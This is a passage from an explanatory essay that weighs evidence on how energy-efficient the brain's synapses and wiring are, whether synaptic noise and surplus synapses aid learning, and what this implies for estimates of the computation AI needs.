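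The ceiling is approximate. The physicist David Wolpert pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that Landauer's formula covers a simple case, with two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature, and that other cases need other formulas. He described Landauer's early results as based on sound intuition but imprecise and slightly mistaken, because physicists then had only a theory of systems at equilibrium, and a working computer is far from equilibrium.

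Cannell's argument begins with a different problem. A computer can't run right at the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, because random thermal motion sometimes flips a stored bit. In his simple model, the chance of an error is e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy spent on the bit. Spending exactly kT ln 2 gives an error half the time, which is useless. At body temperature, spending 0.1 electronvolts (1.6e-20 joules) lowers the error rate to about 2%, and 1 electronvolt lowers it to about 6e-17. So a reliable bit takes around 50 times the Landauer limit. One of Cannell's critics disputed this factor, arguing that some methods of erasing a bit could be highly reliable at close to kT ln 2.

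### From one switch to ten watts

Cannell treats a synaptic event as roughly one analogue multiplication of the incoming signal by the synaptic weight. An analogue device represents a number by a physical amount, such as how many ions cross a membrane. If each ion crosses at random, a count of N ions fluctuates by about √N, so only about √N levels can be distinguished. Distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell's figure is 100,000, which he says matches estimates of how many ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical synaptic event. At 0.1 electronvolts per ion, a multiplication using 100,000 ions takes at least 1.6e-15 joules.

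He then adds the energy needed to carry signals. He divides a wire into segments about a nanometre long and assigns each segment the energy needed for a reliable bit, which comes to about 1e-19 joules per bit per nanometre. He assumes that the brain's wiring carries an average of 10 bits per second, and his total implies about 1e18 nanometres, or a million kilometres, of axons and dendrites.

| Part of the brain's work | Minimum power on Cannell's assumptions |
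|---|---|
| 1e14 synaptic events per second | 0.16 W |
| 1e15 synaptic events per second | 1.6 W |
| Wiring, with less reliable signals | 0.1 W |
| Wiring, with reliable signals | 1 W |

Depending on which rows are combined, the minimum is between about 0.3 and 2.6 watts, and the brain uses roughly 4 to 40 times as much. Cannell concludes that the brain is "at or within an OOM or so" of the limit, where an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.

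This part of Cannell's estimate depends heavily on how precise synapses are, which is a question for neuroscience. He assumes 8 bits. Each extra bit of analogue precision doubles the number of levels and so quadruples the number of ions needed. Cannell gives 5 bits as a direct estimate for synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. At that precision, a synapse would need about 64 times fewer ions, and the minimum power for 1e14 events per second would drop from 0.16 watts to less than 0.003. He accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, some having only 1 bit, but argues that the few precise ones account for most of the energy.

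Energy measurements give a partial check on Cannell's claim. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) reports that the primate cortex uses 1.6e5 to 2.8e5 molecules of ATP per synapse per second. Cells use ATP as fuel, and each molecule supplies about 8e-20 joules, so a synapse uses around 1e-14 to 2e-14 watts. If a synapse handles one event per second, it uses 8 to 14 times Cannell's minimum energy for an 8-bit multiplication on each event, in line with his claim. If it handles one every ten seconds, the low end of Carlsmith's range, it uses about a hundred times the minimum.

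### Why a synapse that fails can save energy

Using ten times the energy cuts a single switch's error rate by many orders of magnitude. Improving reliability takes much more energy when the brain represents a quantity by adding up many small random contributions. Suppose an average of 1,000 spikes reach a neuron's synapses in a short period, with the exact number varying at random, and the neuron has to register how strong the input is. Its error then depends on how many synapses release transmitter.

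| Release probability | Average number of releases | Random error | Precision | Bits per 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 6.3% | 4.0 bits | 16 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 4.5% | 4.5 bits | 9 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.2% | 5.0 bits | 5 |

Making every synapse perfectly reliable quadruples the number of releases and adds one bit of information. If energy use rises with the number of releases, the reliable version gets less than a third as much information from each joule. The extra bit may also be no use to a neuron that only has to decide whether to fire. Lowering the release probability saves only so much energy, because the sending cell uses energy on every spike, whether or not the synapse releases transmitter. At very low release probabilities, most of the cell's energy goes to spikes that release none.

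In *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures*, Levy and Baxter (2002) proposed that evolution settled on a compromise between how fast neurons process information and how much energy they use. They modelled this trade-off and concluded that the randomness of synaptic transmission is optimal for one kind of processing when energy use is taken into account.

Whether synaptic failures save energy depends on how the cells connect. Harris, Jolivet and Attwell (2012), quoted in the BioNumbers database entry *Information speed arriving at- and transmitted from- synapse*, calculated the case of a synapse with a single release site. They divided time into 2.5-millisecond intervals, each with a 1% chance of containing a spike, so the synapse receives an average of 4 spikes per second, carrying 32 bits. If each spike has a 25% chance of triggering release, the synapse passes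 on 6.8 bits per second at about 24,000 ATP per bit. If every spike triggers release, it passes on all 32 bits at 20,500 ATP per bit. Failures at a single isolated release site therefore lose information without reducing the energy used per bit.

Unreliable release can be efficient when one cell reaches another through several release sites, because only one of them has to release for the signal to get across. Harris and colleagues predicted that the best release probability falls as the number of connections rises. BioNumbers' *Probability of release of vesicle at synapse* lists values from their paper that fit this prediction: about 0.7 for connections with one site, 0.25 to 0.4 with four, and about 0.1 with ten. If the sites act independently, the chance that at least one of them releases is 70% with one site, 68% to 87% with four, and 65% with ten. A connection can therefore transmit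 most spikes even when each of its sites fails nine times out of ten, so the failure rate of single sites overstates how much the brain loses to noise.

Experiments on living cells support the general idea that synapses give up some information to save energy. In *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* (2015), Harris and colleagues studied cells in the thalamus that relay signals from the eye. They injected currents that imitated synapses at strengths from a tenth of normal to twelve times normal. At normal strength, the cells transmitted an average of 20.6 bits per second. Stronger synapses increased this rate, but information per unit of energy peaked at about normal strength. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* (2019) extends the finding to synapses that carry signals from the thalamus to the cortex. Both studies varied the strength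 of the synapse's effect, so they do not directly test whether failing to release neurotransmitter is energy-efficient.

Some evidence, however, suggests that more reliable synapses use energy more efficiently. *High-Probability Neurotransmitter Release Sites Represent an Energy-Efficient Design* found that nerve terminals with a release probability of 0.33 released 0.13 molecules of the neurotransmitter glutamate per ATP, compared with 0.06 for terminals with a probability of 0.11. Its model puts the most efficient release probability at about 0.76. *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* counters that this counts only the sending cell's energy, while the receiving cell uses far more to pump ions back out. The measure also favors terminals that release more glutamate, even if the extra glutamate carries no information. In the model in *Short-term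 synaptic depression can increase the rate of information transfer*, information per unit of energy hardly depends on release probability, as long as the delayed releases that follow some spikes stay in proportion to the prompt ones.

Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, conclude from this literature that noise increases the total information a synapse transmits only under restricted conditions, but increases the information per release under a wider range of conditions. Their reading of the evidence is reasonable, and it makes noise a plausible way to save resources, but it doesn't show that the brain has found the optimum.

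Later work looked at whole networks. In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (2021), Schug, Benzing and Steger simulated networks that learned a task while their synapses failed at random and adjusted their release probabilities. The failures improved energy efficiency, and the networks came to use most of their energy on a small set of important synapses. In *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* (2024), Malkin and colleagues trained an artificial network to classify inputs accurately, with a penalty for reliable synapses. After training, some synapses were precise and others were noisy. Both studies assigned energy use to synapses to imitate living ones, so a graphics card running the same networks would not get these savings.

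### A hundred million times the minimum

Other researchers put the brain far from the Landauer limit. Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998) measured how much energy signals use in the blowfly's eye and estimated that cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum. Later papers describe their result for a single synapse differently. Schreiber and colleagues (2002) report it as more than 100,000 ATP per bit, while Harris and colleagues describe their own figure of 24,000 ATP per bit as similar to it. Even 24,000 ATP per bit is about 650,000 times the Landauer limit.

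Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide the cortex's energy use between long-distance communication and computing, which is what a neuron does with its inputs to decide whether to fire. They find that a neuron's computation falls short of the best possible bits per joule by a factor of 100 million. A preprint of the paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computing and 3.5 watts for communication. The split is sensitive to assumptions. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put the ratio of communication to computing at about 20.

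Levy nevertheless thinks that neurons are efficient. In an earlier paper, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication and predicted that one part of the remainder runs close to the physical limit. Levy and Calvert also estimated twice how many synaptic transmissions it takes to make a cortical neuron fire, and their results of 2,000 and 2,500 are close to the number that gives the most bits per joule, about 2,000. The agreement suggests that neurons are energy-efficient, given that they have to be cells and send signals over long distances.

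Levy and Calvert's factor of 1e8 and Cannell's factor of about ten differ mostly because they measure different work. Levy and Calvert count the information a neuron produces, while Cannell counts every synaptic event that contributes to it as a multiplication worth the energy. His minimum for one such multiplication is already about 5e5 times the Landauer limit. If a neuron needs 2,000 of them to fire once, it would use about 1e9 times the Landauer limit per spike even if it exactly met his standard. Whether the brain is nearly optimal or wasteful by eight orders of magnitude depends largely on whether those multiplications count as useful output or as overhead.

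### The prize thread

Cannell's essay impressed Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, but he could not tell whether it was correct. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he offered a prize for checking its technical claims and promised to reward contributions that moved the debate forward, without judging who was right.

Yudkowsky asked how the brain could be anywhere near the thermodynamic limit when a synapse uses about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules to pass on one spike. The cell then has to collect those molecules again and pump back the thousands of ions that flood through the membrane. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it during learning, and that an analogue device needs many ions or molecules to do this precisely. Yudkowsky replied that none of this explains why the task needs a 10,000-fold redundancy. Cannell's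 answer does explain why an 8-bit *analogue* multiplication needs so many particles, but it leaves open whether thinking requires 8-bit multiplications, or one at every synapse.

Another reader, who worked on hardware for running AI models, argued that if a synapse has only 4 bits of precision and the rest is noise, a digital system with a few more bits and fewer redundant synapses could greatly outperform a brain at the same power. Cannell replied that AI developers have been moving in the opposite direction, from 32-bit numbers to 16 and then 8, and he expected them to end up at about 4. This is a good reply to the claim that low precision cripples a system, but it does not address redundancy, since a network can use 4-bit numbers and still have more synapses than it needs.

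The objection most relevant to computing estimates is that simulating a system can take more computation than the system itself performs. If simulating the particles in a box of gas took at least 1e15 FLOP/s, it would be odd to conclude that the gas performs 1e15 FLOP/s. Similarly, a critic argued, Cannell may have shown that nobody can simulate a brain synapse by synapse on much less than 10 watts, but not that human thinking needs all those synaptic events. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) makes the same distinction between simulation and computation, and credits Carlsmith with keeping to it.

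Cannell answered that the comparison with gas is unfair, because neuroscience and the success of artificial neural networks both suggest that synapses do the same kind of useful work as the weights in a network. But he agreed that how many synaptic events thinking requires is "clearly a software efficiency question". He said that a graphics processor may be capable of 1e15 operations per second, but you can't tell from that how well a given program uses them. This concession matters a lot to anyone estimating how much computing AI needs, because the number of operations required is what they are trying to find out.

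The longest argument was about wires. Several physicists and engineers objected that Landauer's principle concerns erasing information, whereas a wire loses energy because of its resistance and because the sender must charge it. These losses depend on the wire's material and shape, so no natural constant sets the loss per nanometre. A reader of the original essay gave the example of 10-gigabit Ethernet, which runs through 100 metres of copper cable and uses 2 to 5 watts at each end. That works out at 2e-21 to 5e-21 joules per bit per nanometre, 20 to 50 times less than Cannell's figure for reliable signals. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, also rejected the claim that wire losses in today's chips are almost as low as they will ever be.

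Cannell replied that his formula predicts the measured losses of real chip wires, which would be a strange coincidence if the formula were meaningless. For metal cables he changed the segment length from about 1 nanometre to about 10, the distance an electron travels between collisions, and got around 1e-21 joules. But if the right length varies with the material, the formula looks more like a summary of how particular wires behave than a limit on all wires. Using 1e-21 instead of 1e-19 lowers the minimum for the brain's wiring from 1 watt to 0.01. Combined with 5-bit synapses at 1e14 events per second, this puts the whole brain's minimum at roughly a thousandth of the 10 watts it uses. Brains have axons and can't grow copper cables, though, so the narrower claim that the brain is economical for something made of cells still stands.

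Byrnes doubted that any of this matters much for AI. He argued in the prize thread that even if a machine used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less than the minimum wage. A 20-kilowatt machine would cost $2 an hour to run, assuming a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell largely agreed, though he thought energy would still limit robots. He also calculated that the world's entire energy production, under 5 terawatts by his figure, could run only 250 million such machines.

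### The fewest joules and the fewest operations

Saving energy and saving operations can require opposite designs. A commenter on Cannell's essay gave the example of calculating the sine of an angle. A program that has only two clock cycles must look up the answer in a huge stored table, while a short program with 200 cycles can calculate it. Neurons are slow, so the brain, like the first program, has time for only a few steps in sequence. If recognising an object took 1,000 sequential steps of 10 milliseconds each, an animal would need ten seconds to identify a predator. A chip running at a gigahertz could finish 1,000 simple steps in a microsecond.

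Cannell accepted that the parallel version of an algorithm tends to need somewhat more computation, but argued that it usually saves energy because it can keep stored values next to where they are used. Moving data often takes more energy than computing with it. This is a sound defence of the brain's design, and it also means that an energy-efficient brain may use more operations than a serial program would.

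Efficient parts don't guarantee an efficient method. A program that sorts a million names by comparing every pair makes about 5e11 comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 2e7. Even on a chip that performs each comparison at the lowest possible energy, the first program would use about 25,000 times as much energy as the second. Cannell's figures for ions and wires apply to the energy used by each operation in the brain, and would be the same whichever algorithm the brain was running.

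Cannell's argument does offer some indirect evidence about the brain's algorithms. He points out that evolution shaped the brain's learning algorithms over the same period as its cells. Synaptic events use energy, so an animal whose brain could do the same work with a tenth as many would have needed less food, and natural selection would have favored such savings where they were possible. This should lower confidence in very large savings from algorithms that neurons could have run. It gives much less reason to doubt savings from algorithms that need fast sequential steps or exact arithmetic, because evolution had no parts that could run them.

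## The case that noise and spare capacity are needed for learning

The arguments about energy leave out learning. Some researchers think that noise and surplus synapses help the brain learn. If they are right, a chip might still work without either after training, but an estimate of the computation needed for training would have to account for them.

Noise could help a brain learn by recording how uncertain each synaptic weight is, by producing variations whose results the brain can compare, or by keeping it from overfitting to chance details of its experience.

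### Noise as a measure of uncertainty

A synapse has to find a useful weight using only the activity of the two cells it connects and, at best, a noisy signal of how well things went. Aitchison, Pouget and Latham (2014), in *Probabilistic Synapses*, propose that each synapse therefore stores both its best estimate of the right weight and the variance of that estimate, which measures how far off it might be. *Nature Neuroscience* published a later version in 2021.

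Their starting point is a standard learning rule, the delta rule. It changes the weight of every synapse that has just received a spike by αδ, where δ is the error in the neuron's output and α is a learning rate that all the synapses share. In their own rule, each synapse has a separate learning rate:

α = s² / s_δ²

Here s² is the variance of the synapse's estimate and s_δ² is the variability of the error signal. Suppose s_δ² is 100, the error is −10, and two synapses have variances of 1 and 4. Their learning rates are 0.01 and 0.04, so the first weight falls by 0.1 and the second by 0.4. Both estimates also become more certain, with variances falling to 0.99 and 3.84. Between spikes the variance rises again, because the correct weight drifts as the animal and its surroundings change. This is a form of Bayesian inference, the revision of probabilities as evidence comes in.

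A separate hypothesis is that synaptic noise conveys uncertainty. Each time a spike arrives, the size of its effect would be a random draw from the synapse's distribution over possible weights, so the effect would vary more when the weight was less certain. Other parts of the brain could then use this variability to judge how far to trust a result. On this account, synaptic failures are useful because they contribute to the variability.

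Aitchison and colleagues tested their learning rule on a simulated neuron with 1,000 synapses whose ideal weights drifted over about 15 minutes. Their rule made smaller errors than the delta rule, even when the delta rule had the best possible fixed learning rate. It also did better than standard rules when the error signal was only a yes or no, when it gave the size of the error but not its direction, and when there was no feedback at all. But to keep the comparison fair, they made the synapses equally noisy under both rules, so the improvement came from storing the variance and adjusting the learning rate, not from the noise.

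A program can store a variance for every weight and keep the weights steady. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* describes MESU, a learning rule for artificial networks that closely matches the proposed rule for synapses and uses each weight's variance to scale its updates. Storing the variance doubles the memory needed for weights. Updating a weight and its variance takes roughly a dozen FLOP per synaptic event, more than Carlsmith's low allowance of 1 but well under his high allowance of 100.

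The theory also predicts how much real synapses should vary. A synapse gets information only when a spike arrives, so one whose input fires often should have a more certain estimate of its weight and vary less. The variance of its effect divided by the average effect should be inversely proportional to the square root of the firing rate, so quadrupling the rate should halve the ratio. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this gives a slope of −0.5.

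Aitchison and colleagues checked this with data from mouse visual cortex. The experimenters had estimated the cells' firing rates in living animals, then measured the connections between those cells in tissue slices. The slope was −0.62, which differs significantly from zero but not from −0.5. The most obvious source of error, the dye used to record activity, should have pushed the slope the other way.

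*Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, which Aitchison also co-wrote, offers a different explanation for the same pattern. The study trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with a penalty for reliable synapses. Synapses became reliable only where a small error in their weight would have spoiled the result. The reliable synapses also tended to have busier inputs and lower learning rates, as the Bayesian theory predicts. Malkin and colleagues proved that the two explanations are linked, because lowering the combined penalty for errors and reliability also brings the network closer to Bayesian inference.

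Two incompatible explanations fit the mouse data. The brain may use synaptic noise to reason about uncertainty, or it may only look that way because the brain is saving energy. To decide between them, someone would have to find out whether later stages of the brain use the uncertainty or ignore it. If the second explanation is correct, a chip has no reason to copy the noise, because it doesn't have a synapse's energy constraints.

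### Noise as exploration

Random variation can also help a learner find which way to change. Suppose a neuron's output is 5, the best output is 6, and the only feedback is a reward that grows as the output approaches 6. If the output is always 5, the reward never changes, so it gives no information about whether the output should rise or fall. If noise makes the output vary between 4 and 6, higher outputs get more reward, and the neuron can strengthen the synapses that contributed to them.

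Learning this way becomes slow when many synapses vary at once, because it takes many trials to separate one synapse's effect from the others'. Aitchison and colleagues cut their simulated neuron from 1,000 synapses to 100 for the case where feedback gave only the size of the error, because that problem was much harder.

Artificial networks usually avoid the difficulty by using backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate whether to raise or lower each weight. Malkin and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether brains do anything similar. If they don't, they may use random variation instead, which is much less useful on a chip that can calculate the direction of each change.

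Any learner that has to discover by trial whether an unfamiliar action works must do some exploration. But it can choose its actions at random without making each synapse random. A person makes at most a few deliberate choices per second, while the brain handles at least 1e13 synaptic events per second by Carlsmith's figures, so generating the random numbers needed to explore actions would add almost nothing to the total computation.

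Connections between neurons change strength, appear and disappear partly at random. In *Network Plasticity as Bayesian Inference*, Kappel, Habenschuss and colleagues (2015) propose that these changes let the brain explore possible networks, sampling from a probability distribution that favours those that fit both its experience and its built-in expectations. They argue that this explains how the cortex generalises so well to new situations and compensates for disturbances.

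Some evidence suggests that wiring changes matter for learning. De Schutter, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019*, says networks of neurons can rewire themselves within tens of minutes, and that these changes accompany improvements at tasks. That doesn't show that the useful changes are random. *Learning as filtering* points out that an earlier model, in which the turnover of connections samples possible weights, assumed a fixed task and a fixed number of examples, and an animal has neither. A program that copied this sampling would keep changing its weights after it had found a good set, so it would do more computation than a program that stopped there.

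### Noise as protection against overfitting

Schug and colleagues note that researchers often interpret neural noise either as a representation of uncertainty or as a way to prevent overfitting. A system overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and so does worse on new ones. In the second interpretation, noise helps because a network with unreliable connections can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

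One can work this out for a single neuron that adds up its inputs. Suppose each synapse releases transmitter with probability p, independently of the others, and has an average effect of m. If the neuron's output should be y, the average squared error over many trials is

(y − Σm)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σm²

where the sums cover the synapses that have just received a spike. The first term is the error that a noiseless neuron with the same average weights would make. The second comes from the failures, and it grows with the square of each weight.

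De Schutter says only about 20% of spikes trigger release, so p is 0.2 and the factor (1 − p)/p is 4. If the neuron needs a total effect of 10 and gets all of it from one synapse, failures add 4 × 10² = 400 to the squared error. If it gets an effect of 1 from each of ten synapses, failures add only 10 × 4 × 1² = 40. Learning with this noise therefore favours many small weights over a few large ones, which often helps a system cope with examples it hasn't seen.

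But a program can get the same benefit without noise by adding the formula's second term to the error that training reduces. In a network with many layers, the noise passes through further steps, and no penalty this simple reproduces its effect exactly. Even then, the noise is no longer needed once training ends, and the program can switch to the average weights.

Malkin and colleagues' experiment doesn't show any benefit of this kind. The network's accuracy on images it hadn't seen during training fell as the synapses became noisier. If overfitting had been a serious problem, a little noise should have raised this accuracy. However, recognising digits is easy, and the training already included a separate penalty for large weights, so there may have been little overfitting left to prevent.

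Schug and colleagues' model uses unreliable release to address a related problem, in which learning something new overwrites something old. It makes important synapses harder to change. Elastic Weight Consolidation, an existing method for artificial networks, also protects important weights, but it needs a signal that a new task has begun and a separate phase for storing what the network has learned. Schug and colleagues' model needs neither, which is an advantage for an animal, whose tasks don't come with labels. But this advantage comes from adjusting how easily each weight changes, which a program could do without random failures.

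### The cost of adding randomness

If some form of learning needs noise, Carlsmith expects a computer to supply it with little extra work. The number of vesicles a synapse releases appears to follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a fixed number of coin tosses, and Paul Christiano told him that sampling from an approximation of this distribution would take little computation.

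If synaptic failures are independent, a program can add up the averages and variances of all the events that reach a neuron, then draw one random number for the total instead of one for each synapse. This takes one extra addition per event, plus the draws. If a draw takes 10 FLOP and the program makes one per neuron every 10 milliseconds, the draws add 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is a thousandth of the top of Carlsmith's range but ten times the bottom. Christiano's point holds for most of the range, but near the bottom, simulating the noise would take more computation than simulating the signals.

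The shortcut would also fail if the brain used its noise in more complex ways. For example, if the failures at two synapses were linked, adding their variances would give the wrong answer. If a learning rule depended on which synapses had released transmitter, the program would have to draw a random number for each synapse. De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain does such things, and thinks it is dangerous to simplify the brain's mechanisms before understanding them.

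De Schutter's doubt applies mainly to brain emulation. He also told Carlsmith that one could probably build AI systems that have very little to do with how the brain works, and that people often confuse this question with that of which brain features produce intelligence. If the goal is only to match the brain's performance on certain tasks, the complexity of its randomness matters only if those tasks depend on it.

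### How much the brain stores

Spare capacity might matter more for learning than noise does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argued that the brain has vastly more synapses than it needs to store what it knows. His estimate starts from GPT-3 and a guess that about a tenth of the human cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model also has, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip.

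| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 32 bits each | 700 GB |
| GPT-3 after compression, with little loss of performance | 100 GB |
| What one person knows of the same subjects, at a hundredth of that | 1 GB |
| The whole cortex, if a tenth of it holds that 1 GB | 10 GB, or about 1e11 bits |
| Average for each of 1e14 synapses | 0.001 bits |

Only the first row is a direct calculation. The compression, the factor of 100 and the tenth of the cortex are guesses. As a check, Byrnes notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which seems to him too high, if anything.

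Sandberg and Bostrom report that in theoretical models, one kind of memory network can store slightly less than 1 bit per synapse. By that measure, Byrnes's estimate implies that the brain uses about a thousandth of its capacity.

A commenter on the post objected that the comparison with language models is nearly circular, because it depends on the assumption that a 2022 language model already held everything needed for human-level language ability. The commenter considered how much capacity that ability requires to be the hardest part of the question. Byrnes replied by asking what the missing hundreds of gigabytes could contain. He had already argued that models for recognising speech, analysing images and controlling robots can each fit in under a gigabyte.

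His reply makes a very large store of facts less likely, but the argument is still circular, since those models might also have been too small to match people. Jacob Cannell raised a related objection to a draft of the post, finding it implausible that GPT-3 contained 100 times as much linguistic information as a person, because people are more capable. Byrnes thinks people are more capable for other reasons, especially their ability to work out how to do something new.

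The answer depends heavily on that factor of 100. If a person knows as much about these subjects as the compressed GPT-3, the whole cortex stores 1,000 GB, or 0.08 bits per synapse. That is 80 times Byrnes's figure, but the cortex would still have more than ten synapses for each bit it stores.

In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB, or about 0.01 bits per synapse. He did so after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text would take up about 3 GB, nearly a third of the original limit, if Peek's brain compressed it well, and possibly much more if it didn't.

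### Why synapses might outnumber stored bits

Byrnes's second correction in 2024 was that he had confused the information a system stores with the amount it could store. A language model with 100 billion weights trained on a single word has enormous capacity but stores almost no information. He now thinks the unused capacity may be important for learning. In his view, a small part of the cortex would hold the model of the world that a person believes and acts on. The rest would hold a huge number of candidate hypotheses, nearly all false, and track the evidence for each in case it builds up.

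This was a change of mind. In the discussion under the original post, he had found it implausible that a brain would have a thousand times more capacity than it needed just to learn from less data. The new idea is still a guess, and he had earlier suggested other reasons for the surplus. They have very different consequences for computing estimates:

| Possible reason for the surplus | Could a computer store less? | Could a trained system do fewer operations? |
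|---|---|---|
| The brain learns the same feature detector separately in many places | Yes, one copy is enough | No, it still has to apply the detector in every place |
| One stored fact takes part in many calculations | Yes | No, it still has to do the calculations |
| Several neighbouring synapses work as one connection | Yes | Yes, about tenfold if ten synapses form a group |
| Spare synapses hold candidate hypotheses | Yes, once learning has stopped | Perhaps, if it can skip them |

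The first of these is easiest to see in the visual cortex, which has to detect edges in every part of the field of view. Suppose an edge detector has 100 weights and the cortex needs it at 200,000 positions. The cortex can't share one set of weights between positions, so it needs 20 million synapses. A convolutional network, a common type of image-recognition program, stores the 100 weights once, which reduces memory by a factor of 200,000. It still does 20 million multiplications to cover the whole image, so it saves no operations. Sharing weights also helps with training, because an edge seen at one position improves the detector at every position. Byrnes notes that the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex and that he has no equally neat explanation for most of the rest.

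De Schutter suggests another reason for overlap, unrelated to learning or computing. If each protein, cell or brain region had a unique function, one bad mutation could disable the whole system. When functions overlap, another part can take over, though performance suffers somewhat, and only such a system can evolve by random mutation. An engineer who can test and correct a design doesn't need this kind of overlap during training or afterwards.

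Compressing a brain's knowledge could even increase the number of operations. The reader who disputed Byrnes's GPT-3 comparison pointed out that some compact networks for storing a three-dimensional scene use all their weights to look up a single point, while a much larger table can find the same point in a few steps. Cannell made a similar argument about the brain, as Byrnes understood him. Byrnes answered that the brain doesn't seem to do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3, so its bulky storage can't be saving much computation. But that comparison is inconclusive, because slightly different figures could reverse it.

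### Shrinking a network after training

Engineers can shrink a trained network by pruning it (deleting the weights that matter least), storing its weights with fewer bits, or distilling it (training a small network to imitate its outputs). Byrnes cites the conventional wisdom that training a large network and then shrinking it gives better results than training a small one from the start. His theory would explain this, since the large network would need room for its hypotheses while it learns but could discard most of them afterwards.

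Carlsmith cites a compression tool called Learn2Compress, which produced an image classifier 22 times smaller than the Inception v3 network but only 4 times smaller than MobileNet v1, with a drop in accuracy of 4.6% to 7%. MobileNet v1 was already more than five times smaller than Inception v3, so much of the apparent saving comes from choosing a large network as the baseline. A smaller file also doesn't guarantee a matching cut in operations, because an image classifier uses many of its weights repeatedly.

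The example doesn't test whether the small network needed a large one to learn from. A test would compare training a large network and then shrinking it with training a small network for longer, using the same total training compute for each. An alternative to the theory of hypotheses is that large networks may be easier to train. Byrnes himself points to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small part that could have learned the task alone because it happened to start with good weights. If so, the extra weights help by making it more likely that the network contains such a part, and a developer who could identify that part in advance wouldn't need the rest.

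In Malkin and colleagues' experiment, the network was considerably more accurate when they set the amount of noise separately for each synapse than when every synapse had the same noise, even at the same average noise level. Rounding a weight to fewer bits also introduces an error, although a fixed one, so the result is some evidence that a trained network should tolerate coarse values for most of its weights, as long as the important ones stay precise.

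### Training with coarse weights

Learning needs more precision than using what has been learned, because it works through many small changes. Suppose a trained system works well with weights rounded to steps of 0.03, which gives about 32 levels (5 bits) between 0 and 1. During training, each example might shift a weight by only 0.0003. If the program rounds to the nearest step after each example, the weight never changes, even after a thousand examples that should have raised it by 0.3.

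One solution is to keep a more precise copy of every weight during training and round it only when calculating the network's output. With 16 bits, the steps between 0 and 1 are about 0.000015, small enough to record each change. The networks in Malkin and colleagues' study worked in a similar way. They used noisy weights for each calculation, but the training program adjusted each weight's average precisely.

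The other solution is to round at random. The program moves the weight up a full step of 0.03 with a probability of 1% and otherwise leaves it alone. After a thousand examples, the weight has moved up ten steps on average, or 0.3, as it should have. The result varies by about three steps between runs, but some of that error averages out over many weights.

Random rounding is a clear case in which noise helps a system learn, and it applies to silicon as much as to synapses. A synapse with only a few distinguishable strengths could learn from tiny amounts of evidence if it changed rarely and at random. But random rounding saves only memory, not operations, because the program still has to calculate each update and also has to draw a random number.

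### Running a trained system and training one

A trained system with fixed weights doesn't need noise to explore better weights, prevent overfitting or round updates, but it might still need to represent uncertainty. Running the same calculation ten times with randomly varied weights takes ten times as many operations, while carrying a variance alongside each total takes roughly twice as many additions. Removing the noise can save that extra work, but Carlsmith's low figure doesn't include the extra work, so removing it can't bring the system below that figure.

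Removing spare capacity could save more, but only if the system can stop learning or separate learning from ordinary use. Byrnes thinks a human-level AI would have to keep learning while it works. He guesses that updating candidate hypotheses matters for less than 1% of synaptic events, and that a much smaller, compressed model would be enough for the rest.

The saving is sensitive to that guess. Suppose the compressed model needs a hundredth of the operations. If the system uses the full network 1% of the time, the average number of operations falls about 50-fold. If it uses the full network 10% of the time, the number falls only about 9-fold, and the reduction could never exceed 10-fold, however few operations the compressed model needs.

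During training, spare capacity can make up for a shortage of experience. The reader who disputed the GPT-3 comparison argued that a larger network does more computation on each example but learns more from it. Brains need few resources for each synapse but have little time to learn. AI developers have plenty of text but limited memory on their chips, so they have chosen smaller networks and trained them on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. A network a tenth the size does about a tenth of the computation on each example. If it needs five times as many examples to reach the same level, training takes half as much computation, and if it needs twenty times as many, training takes twice as much. Even then, the smaller network needs only a tenth of the computation each time someone uses it.

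## How much one noisy synapse and one neuron compute

The compute needed to run a trained system depends on how many FLOP each synaptic event represents, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. That whole range might be too high if synapses are so noisy that one event conveys almost no information, or too low if neurons do more than add up their inputs.

### A model of release

The textbook model of release is binomial. Suppose a synapse has N release sites, and each site independently releases one vesicle with probability p when a spike arrives. The average number of vesicles released is Np, and the variance is Np(1 − p). The standard deviation divided by the average gives the relative error:

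relative error = √((1 − p) / (Np))

Because release probabilities run from under 0.1 to over 0.9, the error varies widely between synapses:

| Release probability | Relative error with one site | Relative error with five sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300% | 134% |
| 0.25 | 173% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 45% |
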